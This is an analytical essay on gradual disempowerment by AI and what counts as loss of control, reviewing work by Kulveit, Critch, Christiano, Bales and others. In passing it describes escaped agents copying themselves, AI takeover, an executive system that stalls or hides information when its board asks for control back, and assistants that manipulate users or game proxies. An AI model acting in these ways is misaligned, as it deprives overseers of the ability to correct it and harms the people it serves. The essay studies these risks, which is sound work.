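Past governments and economies have treated people appallingly, but they still needed them. That need gave victims some leverage and caused systems that failed to meet basic human needs to collapse eventually. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit on mistreatment. People have corrected their institutions through means such as strikes, elections, consumer choice, tax resistance and revolt. Disempowerment is the weakening of these means, so the further it goes, the less people can do to reverse it.

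International competition makes delegation to AI harder to reverse. If one country gave up the economic benefits of AI to preserve its citizens' influence, countries that did not would become more powerful. Larger benefits would also create a stronger incentive to evade restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard mandatory human oversight, limits on AI autonomy and taxes on AI revenue mainly as ways to gain time. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment, but they think intervention is still possible.

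*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in military settings could decline in steps too small to detect until people had already ceded their authority. An army might let a system rank targets for analysts to review, then let it leave out the unlikely ones, and later find that its officers see only the targets the system has picked.

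These arguments show that reversal would become harder, not that it would become impossible. Kulveit and colleagues use the phrase "effectively irreversible". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a limited interruption of control do not meet this standard. The ten firms are not permanently disempowered under it as long as some government can still bind them. The society of obedient systems is not permanently disempowered either, if the owners could still agree to switch their systems off and survive the consequences.

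The answer therefore depends on whether the owners and governments that still control individual systems could ever act together, and whether they would want to. An owner who has grown rich from delegation may not want to restore other people's influence. The obstacle to reversal would then be human opposition, which is a familiar political problem, but citizens would have less power to overcome it than before.

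### Three accounts with different premises

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a similar process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that do not adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade mostly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and people who want to shut them down depend on their products. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, with the same ending. He compares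 this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Fixing one company's system might therefore achieve little. But his story assumes that the automated companies can sustain themselves physically without people, and that their real objectives are opaque products of training that may differ from what their boards want. Kulveit and colleagues need neither premise. In their account of gradual disempowerment, people can lose most of their influence well before any such closed economy exists.

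Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual picture of a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries that are too distrustful to cooperate drift into war. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This interconnection makes a global crisis more likely, but it does not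 show that recovery would be impossible. Her account needs several kinds of damage that reinforce each other, some of it from deliberate misuse of AI, and a shock that sets off the collapse. Structural disempowerment needs neither misuse nor a shock, and could happen during a period of peace and economic growth.

Drago and Laine place more weight on the people who would gain. They argue that once AI can do most work, powerful states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil-rich governments neglect their citizens. They call this the "intelligence curse". They expect AI to make money more powerful, because an owner of capital could buy unlimited expert labour without having to recruit or retain talented people. Those who were already rich would keep their advantage, and hardly anyone else could rise by working. Like gradual disempowerment, this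 scenario requires labour-replacing AI, but it also requires that a small group keeps hold of the AI and that no government shares out the proceeds widely. In much of their account, most people lose their influence to other people who are still in control, and it is far from obvious that this counts as humanity losing control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues allow for such concentration of power but think that much of it could pass to AI systems instead, because human owners could not keep up with the speed and complexity of what their systems were doing.

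Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, combines these accounts. He defines "gradual loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's terms, as an accumulation of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But the pathway he draws comes from Kulveit and colleagues and contains no such event. In it, AI displaces workers, who lose their incomes and finally cannot afford to survive. His historical precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares within half an hour. The crash fits Kasirzadeh's account better, since years of quiet automation ended in a sudden shock. It is a poor precedent for lasting disempowerment because prices rebounded within the same half hour.

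### Using AI and delegating to it

All of these accounts depend on organisations handing decisions over to AI, which is different from merely using it. Suppose one bank has an AI system summarise loan applications for its staff, who then decide. A second bank lets its system approve and reject loans without review. A third requires an employee to sign off every decision, but the employee has forty seconds for each one and almost never disagrees. A survey of AI use would count all three banks in the same way, and a survey of whether a human approves each loan would group the third bank with the first, although in practice it is much closer to the second.

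Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures. For companies, these include the fraction of major decisions made primarily by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. They also want statisticians to record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. For governments, they propose tracking the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They would also track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, though this would be hard to interpret because most people couldn't understand tax codes long before AI.

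*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is an attempt to measure disempowerment in actual use, but it concerns individuals. In a large-scale analysis of real conversations, the researchers found AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the user's values, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. They also found users who treated the assistant as an authority over them. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the researchers could not say why. They focused on what they call situational disempowerment, which includes having inaccurate beliefs about reality, because it is easier to study than a person's influence over society.

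These findings show that some people hand over decisions that matter to them even when no competitor forces them to. They do not show how far firms or governments have delegated their decisions. Someone who lets an assistant write a breakup message has given up a choice but has not lost a vote or a job, and this puts no more pressure on the next person to do the same. The researchers say that empirical research on how AI use affects human empowerment is limited so far.

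Evidence for competitive delegation would need to show how often staff overrule the systems they supervise, and whether firms that restore human review lose customers to firms that do not. That would help to measure the private gain, which is 3 in the ten-firm example. The shared cost of 0.5 would be harder to measure, because it is spread over everyone and may not be visible until most firms have delegated. Kulveit and colleagues also list as open research questions how to tell AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and when the loss of influence becomes critical.

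## What control means and who must have it

A driver stuck in a traffic jam has full control of the car. The steering and brakes work, and the driver can pull over at any time. But the driver has little control over when the car will arrive, and nobody on the road controls the traffic. The city council might control it, if it can charge for road use or build a tram line.

Control of AI divides in a similar way. People control a single AI system if they can direct it, modify it and shut it down. They control an outcome if they can reliably bring it about, as when a family that needs a loan can get one. They control the collective direction of their society if they can decide together where it is heading and later change their minds. A bank may have complete control of its lending system while its customers cannot influence whether they get credit and the country cannot influence how credit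 is split between housing and industry. People can also control an outcome without controlling the machine, as when a passenger who cannot steer a train reliably takes it to work.

### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell observe that most writers on the subject are thinking of AI systems that people can no longer constrain, and that they seldom explain what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. A lottery winner has not controlled the draw either, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win.

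Whoever sets the goals might be a person, a company or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians. They also need a means of acting on their surroundings, such as a thermostat, a fleet of lorries or a constitution. Chin and colleagues give four conditions for being in control.

The most basic form of control is the ability to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. A traveller caught in traffic on the way to the airport can book a later flight and still have the holiday, but one who insists on the original flight may lose the whole trip. AI can weaken this ability without disobeying anyone. An organisation that has spent heavily on an AI system built for one set of goals may find the system too expensive to change when those goals change.

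Reaching a goal then requires a working control loop, in which someone or something senses the situation, decides what to do, acts, and senses again. The loop can fail at any of these steps. For example, a bus company that reviews its routes using only data from its mobile app will hardly notice elderly passengers who do not use the app, and may cut the routes they need.

Even a loop that works can be too weak. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that whatever regulates a situation must have enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and so may a powerful heater whose owner has capped its output to save fuel. The payments company Klarna cut back hiring and reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases,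 and the company started recruiting people again.

The last condition is that the goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. A delivery company loses control of its parcels if a driver decides to steal them, even though the lorry works perfectly and the driver is in control throughout. This condition is broader than an AI system's alignment with its principal, since it applies equally to a driver and an employer, two departments of one firm, or a bank and the public.

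Suppose the citizens of the society of obedient systems want their banks to lend more to small farms. They might fail to agree on the goal. Their government might be unable to see how the banks' systems choose borrowers, or might have too few officials to respond to thousands of decisions a second. Or the banks might be pursuing a different goal. Gradual disempowerment is mostly this last kind of failure, which is a failure of alignment in a broad sense.

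Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it. Easily produced fake evidence could overwhelm a court just as the two law firms' filings would, yet no AI system would be running the court. Several parties can also lose control at once. In late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software, so one fault could disable many firms. Citizens can therefore lose control of their society without anyone or anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues also think people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

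They add that control always depends on who is meant to have it and on the level of their goals. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. A government can strengthen its control by restricting what its citizens can say, but this reduces the citizens' control. The claim that "control has been lost" is therefore incomplete unless it includes whose control was lost and over what.

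Humanity is the most awkward candidate for being in control because it has no central authority, no stated objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Some social theorists think that nobody controls political systems and that people can only disturb them and see what happens. If they are right, there is no collective control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions and incentives is a form of control, and they cite the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it has gradually been recovering. This suggests that humanity does have some control, though it has been patchy.

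At this scale, Chin and colleagues say that loss of control can build up through many local and often rational delegations, and they identify it with gradual disempowerment. They would therefore count structural disempowerment as loss of control. But they would also count missed trains and lost elections as minor losses of control. Another worry is that losses of this kind are centuries older than AI.

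Their definition also has trouble with people who lower their aims. Under it, someone who sets only attainable goals and achieves them is in control. Voters who have given up trying to influence banking, taxation and defence, and now vote only about parks, where they always get their way, would therefore count as in control. Chin and colleagues would probably deny this, since they regard giving up after a first failure as a loss of control. They also distinguish being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal. The second idea works better here, because one can ask whether the voters could change the banking system if they wanted to, whatever they want now.

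### Meaningful human control

A stricter idea of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats adopted the principle of meaningful human control, which holds that humans, not computers, should keep control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states supported the principle, although nobody had worked out in detail what it required.

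Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome of its operation to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

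Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it is not enough for a person to be "in the loop". A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options needed to influence what happens. So does a bank employee who has forty seconds to approve each of an AI system's decisions. They also deny that delegation necessarily ends control, so a highly autonomous system could still be under meaningful human control. Here they build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Compatibilists do not base responsibility on a uniquely human power to act outside those causes, so they have no reason to think that responsibility disappears as soon as a machine makes a decision.

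Each lending system could satisfy both conditions. It could respond to what the bank's managers care about, and they could answer for its decisions. However, competition might interfere. The managers might think it wrong to refuse loans to a town that has just flooded, but let their system refuse them because rival banks do. The system would then follow its instructions without responding to a moral reason that the managers hold. One could reply that the managers weighed the reason and overrode it, so the system still reflects their final judgement, but either way the fault is not technical.

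These conditions are harder to apply to the combined effect of all the banks' systems. Nobody decided that voters should lose their influence, though an investigator could trace that outcome to thousands of people who each made one small decision that seemed reasonable. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer their conditions as requirements for designers, and a society has no designer, so applying them to a whole society would be a new use.

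### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what people would lose if AI systems actively seized power, and distinguishes three ways this could disempower them.

Domination is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach decides who trains when and who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that seem worthwhile. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

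People could suffer one of these without the others. AI systems that owned most of the economy might employ people on generous terms, and so have power over them without making their daily lives worse. People might also live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they could not affect. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated, which Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment.

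Bales writes about takeover, but his categories also apply without one. In a footnote he allows that many systems with limited goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. He sets this aside because interactions among many systems would need a separate paper. He also mentions that people might deploy AI so widely that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape. Bales therefore names what people would lose through structural disempowerment, though he does not argue that they will lose it. Domination fits less well because the obedient lending systems have no power of their own over borrowers. If anyone dominates the borrowers, it is the bank.

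### The argument for counting it

These ideas can support a short argument for treating structural disempowerment as loss of control.

1. Loss of control is a lasting inability, brought about by AI, of people to steer what matters to them.
2. Structural disempowerment is such an inability.
3. Therefore, structural disempowerment is loss of control.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The reference to AI is needed because an enormous volcanic eruption could otherwise count. The word "lasting" excludes missed trains and lost elections, though people can disagree about how long an inability has to last. Chin and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They note that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Bales explicitly presents their scenarios as AI loss of control, but they think all of them are describing much the same thing.

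### Must a system have escaped?

Many researchers would reject the opening premise, because they reserve "loss of control" for AI systems that have escaped human control. Most of the definitions that Chin and colleagues collected describe human oversight that fails to constrain an autonomous system, or systems that scheme or undermine control. AI companies also use the term this way. Meta's policy focuses on failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception.

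Ordinary English gives this narrow meaning some support, since someone who says they lost control of a car is talking about the car. The narrow meaning is also more useful to engineers, who can test a model for deception but cannot test it to find out how much influence voters will have in the future.

The main reason to prefer the broader meaning is that people worry about escaped systems because of what might happen to people. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself onto thousands of idle computers, uses a trivial amount of electricity and does nothing else, and nobody can remove it. This is a permanent loss of control in the narrow sense but hardly counts in the broader sense, because people can steer everything that matters to them as well as before. A forecast that included many such agents would be a poor guide to how much danger people were in.

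This shows that the broader meaning is closer to what people fear, but not that escape and structural disempowerment are the same kind of event. Drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning both kill by depriving the body of oxygen, but a town that recorded both as drownings would spend too much on water safety and too little on gas inspections. Someone could agree that structural disempowerment would be as bad as an AI takeover and still want a different name for it.

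One can also defend the conclusion while still treating AI systems as what people lose control of. The phrase "outside anyone's control" in the International AI Safety Report's definition could mean that no one controls any of the systems, or that no one controls all of them taken together. In a traffic jam, each driver controls a car but no one controls the traffic. If the phrase applies to the systems taken together, the society of obedient systems may satisfy it.

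That is a strained reading, because people who say the dogs are out of control usually mean that the dogs are misbehaving. It also includes too much, since nobody controls all the world's spreadsheets taken together and nobody minds. A defender would have to add that the systems together do something important that people want to change and cannot. The definition would then depend on what people can steer, as the broader meaning does.

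### Can the owners still switch everything off?

One objection to the other premise is that every system in the society of obedient systems has an owner who can switch it off. On this view, people can still steer their society but are choosing not to.

The objection relies on a real difference between having an ability and using it. *Who's in Charge?* defines situational disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities. Someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write a comment for a public consultation, and the comment might express values that are not quite theirs. That would be disempowering in this sense even if the person could have written the comment themselves. But Chin and colleagues define control as an ability, so a society that could steer itself but leaves the steering to machines has not lost control in their sense, even if leaving it to them is unwise.

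But people who have lost influence cannot always turn the systems off. A rejected borrower cannot turn off the bank's system. At most, the objection shows that the owners still have control.

It may not even show that, because one owner's switch does not change the direction of the whole. As in the ten-firm example, a firm that stops delegating while the others continue only harms itself. The owners could change direction if they all acted together, so the objection depends on whether a group has an ability that its members could exercise only jointly. A crowd pressing against a narrow exit could get out if everyone stepped back, but no one in the crowd can make that happen. A few stewards with a loudspeaker could. Similarly, a society whose parliament can bind all the banks still controls its direction, even if its parliament does nothing for twenty years. A society whose parliament has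 come to depend on the banks may be closer to the crowd without stewards.

The premise is therefore nearly true by definition, at least if people care about the direction of their society. A society that could still correct its course whenever it chose would not have suffered a lasting loss of influence. The objection is stronger against the claim that a particular society has already reached this point, because anyone making that claim would have to show that joint action is no longer realistic, not just that nobody has tried it.

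In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction, would address disempowerment fairly directly because it would act as a part of its user. Using it would be like having prosthetic legs, whereas relying on an independent agent is like being carried in a sedan chair. The participant concedes that corrigibility is still at the conceptual stage. Another participant agrees with the argument but points out that the researchers who described the problem do not, possibly because they doubt that everyone would have an AI aligned with them. If only banks and ministries had such systems, they would gain power and their customers and citizens would not.

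### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about simple delegation but differ when delegation becomes hard to reverse or control passes to a small group. The table gives the verdict each one most naturally supports.

| Case | AI systems outside anyone's control | Lasting inability to set and reach goals | No meaningful human control | Humanity disenfranchised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot uses an autopilot | No loss | No loss | No loss, if the pilot understands the autopilot | No loss |
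| Each firm can end its delegation to AI, but only at ruinous cost | No loss, if one considers each system separately | Loss, if nobody can change course by other means | No loss for each system, but nobody may answer for the combined result | Partial loss, depending on how much the owners still decide |
| Humanity hands its government to an AI system after an informed vote | Loss, if nobody can take the power back | Loss, if the voters cannot reverse it | Loss once the system stops responding to people's reasons | Loss, if the voters cannot reverse it |
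| A few people keep control of AI and everyone else loses influence | No loss | Loss for most people, none for the few | No loss, if the systems respond to the few's moral reasons | No loss |

A pilot who switches on the autopilot stops adjusting the wings and tail from moment to moment but still decides where the aircraft goes. A definition that counted delegation itself as a loss of control would therefore be wrong. Pilots can also lose control when nothing on board has a goal that conflicts with theirs, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, the unreliable readings contributed to a complete loss of control, and the aircraft crashed.

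The harm that revoking a delegation would cause is a poor test, by itself, of whether people have lost control. It matters more whether they can redirect the systems while they continue to rely on them. Switching off the electricity grid would ruin a country, but few people would say that the country has lost control of electricity. Its government can still set prices, replace power stations and decide which villages to connect.

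A bank may well be able to adjust its lending system but unable to afford any change that its managers or customers would consider important. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the bank then controls the goal of staying in business but not the goal of lending as it thinks right. If no regulator could change the terms on which all the banks compete, this would be a loss of control for both the bank and the public. The International AI Safety Report's definition mentions extreme cost, but only the cost of regaining control over systems that are already outside anyone's control, and the bank's system, considered separately, is still under control.

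The informed vote is a hard case because people choose the outcome. Suppose that everyone in the world votes, after a long and honest debate, to let an AI system set taxes and make laws. If they can recall the system at the next election, they have done something like appointing an unusually powerful civil servant. If they cannot, the system is outside anyone's control once the handover is complete, even though it has never deceived or resisted anybody. Of the four cases, only this one can count as loss of control in the narrow sense without any AI system misbehaving.

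The voters set a goal and achieved it, so the vote was an exercise of control. But it was their last, because they can no longer set a new goal. Chin and colleagues give an ideology that persuades humanity to stop setting its own goals as an example of what could go wrong. Bales complicates the case. Discussing human extinction, he remarks that AI systems carrying out a human plan would in a sense leave humanity directing civilisation. But a plan cannot reflect the new views of people who change their minds, or the views of children born after the vote.

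Voters who consent to the handover still end up with no control, though their consent might make it legitimate, as it does with the basketball coach. Bales leaves open whether some kinds of disempowerment would be desirable. Someone who sells a house no longer owns it, but it would be odd to say they had lost it. "Surrender" might be a better word than "loss" for a handover that people understood and wanted.

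The argument for counting structural disempowerment as loss of control is ambiguous about who must have control. Suppose a hundred people own all the important AI systems, direct them competently and ignore everybody else. No system has escaped, and humanity has not been disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since he counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence over civilisation. Yet almost everyone has lost the ability to steer what matters to them, and the hundred may well dominate them.

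Some experiments support the idea that AI can help one person at another's expense without malfunctioning. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant serving one person while a bystander shared the same environment. When the assistant could intervene directly, the bystander was disempowered in 96% of the generated environments if the assistant worked out the person's goal and helped with that, but in 27% if it tried to increase the person's general ability to act. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. These were small artificial settings, so the percentages are not estimates of how often this would happen in a real economy, but they show that the result depends on what exactly the assistant is trying to do for its user.

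The argument for counting structural disempowerment as loss of control depends on the word "people", both in the definition of loss of control and in its application to structural disempowerment. If "people" means most people, then rule by the hundred is a loss of control, and so is any lasting dictatorship that relies on AI. If it means humanity, including the hundred, then rule by the hundred is not a loss of control. The argument fails if "people" has one meaning in the definition and the other in the application.

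On the stricter reading, structural disempowerment counts as loss of control only if the owners cannot steer either. That could be true of the banks, if competition traps them as it traps the ten firms. It would not be true of the society that Drago and Laine fear, if a small elite kept the AI and decided how to use it. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that much of the elite's power could pass to its AI systems, rule by the few might gradually turn into a society that nobody steers. That would count as loss of control even if no AI system had escaped.

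## Whether disempowerment needs a misaligned system

By definition, structural disempowerment happens without any AI system pursuing goals contrary to human ones. Several alignment researchers doubt that this would ever happen. They think that if people lost their influence over society, at least some of the AI systems involved would have stopped serving their owners along the way. If so, the society of obedient systems is a misleading example, and most of the remedy would be better alignment, which engineers already work on.

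### Whose intentions count

Bengio and colleagues use more than one standard of misalignment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their main definition covers conflict with the intentions of anyone from the developer to society as a whole, but a box on how misalignment arises mentions only the developers' intentions. They also describe an early chatbot that threatened a user as misaligned in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended.

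A lending system can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose it stops lending in a poor district because loans there lose money. It does what its developer and the bank intend, but it conflicts with the intentions of the district's residents. Whether it conflicts with society's intentions depends on how one identifies them. If the law expresses them and the refusals are legal, the system is aligned with society. An opinion poll might give the opposite answer. One could also ask what people would want if they understood where such decisions were leading. If the decisions would leave voters and customers without influence, most people would presumably object, and every system that contributed would count as misaligned.

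On that last reading, the only cases of disempowerment without misalignment would be those in which people lost their influence and did not mind.

The problem with this reading is that it makes a system's alignment depend on what other organisations do. A lending program that is harmless when one small bank uses it would become misaligned when a thousand banks used it, even though nobody had changed its code. A propensity also belongs to a particular system, and no single lending program tends to remove the public's influence over credit.

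A system aligned with society might also have to disobey its owner. To keep lending to the poor district, it would have to approve loans that the bank had told it to refuse. People might welcome this when the bank was wrong. But a system that overrides instructions whenever it calculates that the public would benefit closely resembles the systems that worry researchers who study active loss of control, and it might be wrong about what benefits the public.

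Aligning a system with one party can also reduce another party's control. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that reliably pursues its developer's objectives may leave its users with less control. For example, a developer might want an assistant to keep people subscribed. The assistant would then be aligned with the developer while making it harder for users to cancel.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, takes humanity's interests as the standard instead. It sets out four possibilities for an extremely powerful AI, depending on whether people can control it and whether it promotes human welfare or is hostile to it. One possibility is an AI that nobody controls but that still makes people better off, which shows that losing control is different from suffering harm. But the four possibilities do not cover the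 competing banks, because people control each lending system, no system is hostile, and the harm comes from the combination.

For these reasons, the principal's intentions are the better standard for this question, as long as writers say they are using it. But this standard does not settle the question, because a system could follow its owner's instructions and still fail to serve its owner.

### Would loyal systems raise the alarm?

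A good lawyer warns a client who is about to sign a ruinous contract and suggests a better one, rather than just carrying out instructions. AI systems that truly served their principals might do the same, and it would then be hard for disempowerment to happen without somebody noticing.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this argument in 2021 in the discussion of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's account of automated companies that outgrow human control. Christiano asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening. If food and oxygen became desperately scarce, he argued, a system that served its shareholders ought to put as much effort into securing them as it had put into building factories. Another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, also thought that the systems in the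 story were not aligned with their owners. Critch asked her whether she had inferred this from particular decisions or only from the bad ending. The question is fair because a bad ending does not show that any one system was misaligned.

Carl Shulman, who also took part, applied the argument to governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over 40% of the world's output. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI advisers did not lie to these countries' leaders about an approaching catastrophe, the leaders would be few enough to reach a deal and powerful enough to enforce it.

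The usual reply is that good advice to one party does not change what its rivals do. Suppose that each of the ten firms in the earlier example has a perfectly loyal and truthful adviser. Each adviser reports that universal delegation is bad for its firm but that being the only one to return to human review would be worse, so all ten firms keep delegating despite accurate warnings.

But a good adviser would also propose a contract that returns all ten firms to human review and binds nobody unless everybody signs. A firm that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and it moves from −2 to 0 if all of them sign, so no firm gains by holding out. Advisers could help write an agreement that changes what rivals do, so the reply that advice doesn't affect rivals is too quick.

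Somebody has to inspect the firms and punish cheating, because a firm that signs the contract and then secretly delegates gets 2.5 instead of 0. Critch notes that competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements. A new company could also enter the market without signing. It would then get 2.5, and each of the ten firms would get −0.5.

The contract also helps only because the firms bear the harm. When the harm falls mostly on borrowers and voters, a loyal adviser would tell the bank not to sign. The borrowers' advisers might describe their situation accurately, but the borrowers would have little to offer the banks in return for signing. This kind of disempowerment can therefore happen even if every adviser is honest with its own principal and loyal to it.

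Shulman's argument is therefore stronger against extinction than against a comfortable loss of influence. A president has the same reason as everyone else to avoid dying, but may welcome an adviser's report that citizens are becoming less able to remove the government. Critch also doubted that the danger would always be visible in time. He imagined a part of one society that put efficiency above other human values and grew so gradually that no leader saw a reason to call a meeting. By the time rival countries felt threatened, the leaders would have lost the power to suppress it and the rivals would be copying it.

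Critch answered that the automated chief executive would warn its board and the board would override the warning. At first the executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The executive warns that this will make its decisions less faithful to the board's wishes. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, though every board would like the other boards to stop cutting back on meetings.

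Christiano thought a system was clearly misaligned if it kept the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wanted. He regarded this as a standard example of the problem alignment research exists to solve. He also considered a system misaligned if it took someone's property and did not return it on request.

A good test is how the executive responds if the board changes its mind and asks for the company back. If it stops, explains what it has done and hands over the decisions, it was loyal all along, even if the company then loses its customers to rivals. If it stalls or hides information, it was misaligned. Critch's description fits either version, which may be why the two of them could not agree about it.

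### Would accepting correction be enough?

On LessWrong, an online forum where researchers discuss AI risk, this dispute continued in terms of corrigibility. The forum's reference entry, *Corrigibility*, defines a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere with people's attempts to correct it or their mistakes in building it, even when its goals seem to give it a reason to. A more strongly corrigible agent would also help with the correction, for example by rebuilding its shutdown button if something destroyed it. The entry leaves this out of the basic requirement because people might not want an AI that tries to help them shut it down.

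One participant compared corrigible AI to prosthetic legs and expected it to prevent most of the problem. Another replied that some people might not get such a system, and also mentioned the possible objection that people would lose their influence even if everybody had one.

One of Kulveit's co-authors confirmed that this second objection was their view, writing that even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. The co-author was not certain of this, and said it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

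There are reasons to expect either. Cleverer negotiators could draft better agreements, and AI systems might be able to inspect each other far more closely than human diplomats can. Kosoy argued similarly in the earlier discussion that if an AI thinks there is even a small chance that its rivals will cooperate with systems that cooperate in return, it has an incentive to become one. This seems right only if the systems can verify what the others have become and a wrong guess does little harm. Kosoy herself wanted more research before anyone relied on the argument.

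The co-author countered by imagining several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to make the first irrevocable threat, or the weaker ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave their states powerless.

The co-author also offered an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some have human representatives who argue sincerely for them. Other people in the city do not care about monkeys and focus on their own growth. The representatives cannot always make money as freely as these people can, so they become a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it, and even the monkeys with investments eventually have to sell and are ruined by rent.

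What the analogy shows depends on what the independent people represent. If they stand for AI systems that serve no human being, the story contains misaligned systems by the principal's standard, and it shows only that a loyal representative may not protect its client from disloyal competitors. If they stand for organisations that still have human owners, such as firms whose shareholders want growth, no system needs to be misaligned, but some people gain what others lose. The co-author invited corrections to the analogy. It doesn't show that loyal systems serving everybody equally would leave everybody disempowered.

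Kulveit and colleagues say only that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Their proposed remedies include AI delegates that could argue faithfully for people's interests while keeping pace with the competition that replaces human workers.

### What experiments could settle

No one can run an experiment on a whole society, but a simulation can isolate part of how disempowerment happens. The simulation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* supports the modest claim that a compliant system can disempower someone it does not serve, in this case a bystander.

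The simulation provides little evidence about competing firms, because it had only one assistant and no competition. The bystander had no assistant, so the simulation could not test whether several loyal systems might trap the people they serve.

A better test would give each of several participants an agent that demonstrably follows instructions and put the participants in a situation like that of the ten firms. Only some groups would be able to sign binding agreements. The experimenters would repeat the test with more capable agents for everyone. If more groups escaped the trap as the agents improved, that would support Shulman and Kosoy, and if fewer did, it would support Kulveit's co-author.

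Even a clear result could show only that loyal agents sometimes produce results that all their principals dislike. It could not show that a society of such agents would become impossible to correct, because the experimenters would set the rules and enforce the agreements, whereas real companies lobby to change the rules. The participants would also keep their jobs and votes whatever happened in the experiment.

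### Poor measures of what people want

Two years before his exchange with Critch, Christiano described a slow loss of human influence in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals.

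People would therefore build measurable proxies for what they care about, and the proxies would gradually diverge from the real thing. Companies would use profit to measure how well they serve customers, and would end up manipulating them. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors would grow richer on paper, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was affecting the world.

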